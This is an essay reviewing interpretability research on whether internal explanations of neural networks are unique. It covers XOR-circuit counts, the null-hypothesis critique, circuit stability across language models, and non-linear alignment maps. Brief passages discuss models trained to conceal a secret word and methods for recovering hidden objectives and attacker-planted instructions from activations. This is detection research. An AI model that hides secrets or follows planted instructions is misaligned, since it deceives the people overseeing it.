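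Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each trained model's activations and verbalised the difference, which recovered the word for most of the trained models. Subtraction removes much of what the two models share, including the subject of the conversation. If the verbaliser has learned only from the original model, its weights can't contain the secret, so a correct word is good evidence that the word came from the activations.

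Controls of this kind usually test for a single planted fact. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover every instruction a model has received, using activations from the last 128 tokens of its response. The researchers know the true list, so they can measure omissions and inventions separately. Suppose there are four instructions and the method lists five, of which three match different true ones and two match nothing. Coverage is 3/4 and the invention rate is 2/5. The score is coverage minus 0.4 times the invention rate, which gives 0.59. Lists that are much too long or too short receive a further penalty.

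On this score their method averaged 0.754, against 0.532 for the best alternative. Part of the gap is expected, because they trained their method on the score itself and the alternatives were designed for other purposes. Some instructions, such as a request for a polite email, are also easy to guess from the response alone, so recovering them is weak evidence about what the activations contain. Gressel and colleagues also test hidden objectives and instructions planted by an attacker, which are harder to guess from what is typical. A comparison with a reader that sees only the response would show how many of these could be recovered only with the activations.

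## When several internal explanations fit the same measurements, can one be singled out?

Many of the controls in the previous section rely on a planted fact, so researchers know the right answer in advance. An ordinary trained network has no planted algorithm to check against. A proposed algorithm may pass every test even though others that nobody has thought of would pass too. Researchers can't list all the alternatives for a network as large as a language model, but they can for a very small one.

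### All the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations made of logic gates such as AND and OR. An explanation had to include both the gates the network uses and the units that carry them out.

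They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, they deleted parts of the network, kept any remainder that still computed XOR on its own, and then interpreted each of its units as a gate. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a formula, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and looked for units that behaved like its intermediate steps.

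A search that started with circuits found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. A search that started with algorithms tested only two, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 ways of assigning their steps to units. So neither strategy identified a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

A second network of the same size shows how one circuit can have many interpretations. The circuit has two units in the first hidden layer (P and Q), two in the second (R and S), and an output. Interpreting P as a gate requires choosing a threshold and treating activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and two thresholds work.

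| Inputs | Activation of P | Value with the cut at −0.003 | Value with the cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | between the cuts | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

P computes "not both inputs are 1" with the lower cut and "neither input is 1" with the higher cut. Q has the same three levels, with cuts at 0.230 and 0.693, so we can interpret P as "not both" and Q as "neither", or the other way round. The formula is the same in both cases: R can combine the two into "the inputs are equal", and the output is "not R". A third interpretation keeps P and Q's original roles, interprets S as "not both", and makes the output "S and not R".

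This circuit has 24 valid interpretations, but they use only six combinations of cuts. Interpretations with the same cuts assign the same value to every unit on every input. They differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs, such as "not both" being false while "neither" is true, so counting all 24 overstates the disagreement. P has three levels, so a description that allowed three values could include both "not both" and "neither".

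The algorithm-first strategy uses a stricter test, the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, replace a unit's activation with its activation on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we give P the activation it has when both are 0. If P means "not both", its value and the output should both stay at 1. If P means "neither", its value changes from 0 to 1 and the output should become 0. The output can't be both 1 and 0, so the test would rule out at least one of these interpretations.

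Even so, of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues listed, four passed the interchange test perfectly in this second network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. The larger circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer units idle. These networks are tiny, but a larger one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last layers alone.

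### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content, but it had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 10,000 independent tests on noise produce about 500 false positives.

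*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that much research on neural networks has a related problem, in that many methods for explaining a network return something plausible whatever the network is like. Probes and sparse autoencoders do this even on random networks. Such a method is a statistical estimator, since it takes a finite sample of inputs and activations and returns an explanation. Without a null hypothesis (what the method would find if there were nothing to explain), nobody can tell how surprising its result is.

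The paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. It also recommends that they report how uncertain the result is and compare it with results from randomised copies of the network, as the paper does with probes on BERT. With twenty copies, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, which is below 0.05. Randomising only one block of layers would test whether the finding depends on what that block has learned.

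This remedy can expose explanations that would have appeared anyway, but it can't distinguish between explanations that both fit. Suppose two incompatible circuits reproduce a model's answers equally well, and the method finds nothing as good in any of 20 random copies. Both circuits then have a p-value of 1/21. More data would make the two scores more precise but still equal. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reporting the whole equivalence class instead of one arbitrary member.

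It also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. With probes and other predictive methods, the usual reason is that the allowed explanations are too flexible, and restricting them helps. With interventions, the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient, like the main and backup heads in GPT-2. Restricting the explanations would then hide a pathway, so researchers need more varied interventions.

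### How stable are circuits in language models?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search under slightly different conditions and compare the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, mainly using EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages slopes over several steps. Each of their circuits is a set of connections between components, and they measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

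| What changed between searches | Mean overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling draws examples at random with replacement, so each new dataset repeats some examples and omits about 37 per cent of the originals. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

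The last column makes the low overlap harder to interpret, because a circuit that disagrees with the model on 44 per cent of inputs is a poor explanation, and two poor explanations can differ without showing that there are two good ones. A better example comes from a task where the Llama model completes a range of years. Two settings of the search gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of inputs.

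Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When the researchers measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 exactly, the effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Fast approximations added more noise, often making the variation larger than the average effect. Méloux and colleagues stress that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because better estimates or more data might remove some of the variation.

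In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units and defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

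| Units in the circuit | Typical share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were therefore consistent but not specific, while circuits of neurons were the reverse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and probably does work that nearly every task needs, so removing one also damages unrelated tasks. In the one model tested, features from a sparse autoencoder gave results similar to those for neurons.

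The search method affected which components were included in a circuit more than the task did. Circuits found by two different methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

Circuits with different connections may still implement the same algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, where the model has to predict D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

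The average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, depending on the model and on whether the circuits came from the same band. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.013 to 0.032 more than circuits from different bands, and most of the differences appeared even when the researchers repeated the search within one band. The differences are therefore weak evidence that a model has separate circuits for rare and common words, although circuits for rare words tended to be larger in the four larger models.

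To test what the differences do, they took the connections found in every condition, added those found in only one band, and measured accuracy on all the bands. The added connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own, so a 50-point gain on rare words would come with a gain of about 40 to 48 points elsewhere. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy.

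A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules and checked by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The same tests detected this difference.

I find this convincing for the copying task, though the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached 71.7 per cent on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They didn't test whether the model uses different features inside the same components.

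Their result suggests that we can treat many differences between circuits as harmless, as we do with swapped and rescaled weights. It doesn't help us choose between interpreting P as "not both" and as "neither", which give different accounts of what one unit does in the same circuit.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who answered the objection that replacing part of an activation can trigger an alternative pathway. Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model.

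*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also judges explanations by how useful they are, but points out that even a useful explanation needs a null hypothesis and an estimate of its uncertainty. Claiming that the network carries out one particular algorithm also requires evidence that singles out that algorithm.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on which predictions one needs. All 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit correctly predict the output for every normal input, so any of them is enough for that purpose. But to change the output by altering P, one has to know whether P acts as "not both" or "neither". Explanations that fit equally well can also give different predictions for new inputs. The two bracket rules from the section on single scores agreed on every training string but gave opposite answers on the excluded ones. The choice between such explanations can matter a great deal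 to a safety researcher, who usually wants to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

### Can simplicity decide?

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, can reduce the number of candidates, but in the experiments with logic gates it left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also question whether having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. Exchanging the roles of P and Q gives two explanations with the same formula and number of units, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

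A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as simple. To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables. In practice, the map is an invertible function that gives an activation new coordinates, some of which represent a chosen variable. An interchange intervention replaces those coordinates with their values from another input and converts the result back into an activation. Most researchers allow only linear maps, in line with the linear representation hypothesis.

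*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs that task. The theorem's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, each layer can lead to every possible output, and the network is large enough for the algorithm.

A flexible map can let a network pass an interchange test even if the network never computes the variable being tested. Roughly, if every input has its own activation, the map can assign any values to the algorithm's variables for each input. After an interchange, the coordinates may form a combination that no input produces. The map still has to convert this combination into some activation, and it can be built to produce one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

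The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps and scored them on new examples. The proposed algorithm for the name task has one intermediate step, which identifies the order of the names. The maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to trained models too small to learn the task.

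On a task that compares pairs of vectors, flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy with random networks. For one algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even in trained networks. Sutter and colleagues think their map was not flexible enough to match it. Flexible maps did not match every algorithm in practice, but they matched enough of them to make a perfect score weak evidence for any one algorithm.

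This undermines the idea of choosing the simplest algorithm. A very short algorithm can fit the measurements if a complicated map does the rest of the computation. A fair comparison would also have to count the map's complexity, much as description length does for probes. Restricting the map to linear functions is sensible, but it assumes that the network stores variables linearly and gives the wrong answer if it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

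### Measurements that rule out candidates

More measurements can shrink the set of explanations that fit, without relying on a preference for simpler ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that if at least one allowed explanation answers every question exactly, further questions can only rule out candidates or leave the set unchanged.

New inputs are usually the easiest addition. They distinguished the two bracket rules, and tests on words of different frequency showed that the copying circuits were more alike than they had appeared. New inputs help little with the XOR network, because it has only four possible input combinations and every remaining explanation already fits all four.

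Comparing checkpoints from training can help to judge an alignment. Sutter and colleagues did this for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the name task at around step 3,000. With the most flexible map, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights, so the comparison didn't help. With a linear map, the fit improved roughly as the model's accuracy did and was nearly perfect only at the end. This is better evidence that training produced the structure, but it would not distinguish two algorithms whose fits improved together. A circuit found at one checkpoint may not describe the model at a later one. Li and Subramani found that circuits in OLMo-2-1B were most consistent across examples within the first 32 billion tokens of training and became less so afterwards.

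Interventions can separate explanations that agree on every input. In the XOR circuit, R means "the inputs are equal" and S means "not both inputs are 1". The circuit could compute its output as "not R" or as "S and not R". These differ only when R and S are both false, which never happens in a normal run, because inputs that are both 1 are also equal. To create that case, we can run the circuit on the inputs 1 and 1 and replace only R's activation with the one it has for 0 and 1. The output should then be 1 if the circuit computes "not R" and 0 if it computes "S and not R". A single replacement is enough here, but joint interventions are necessary when one component can make up for the removal of another, because removing them one at a time can make each look unused.

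In a large model, it is hard to know which combinations to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing the experiments expected to reduce uncertainty the most, which are those where the remaining interpretations predict different results. If each result is a yes or a no, reducing 45,543 interpretations to one would take at least 16 results in the worst case. Interpretations that predict the same result for every possible intervention could not be separated this way.
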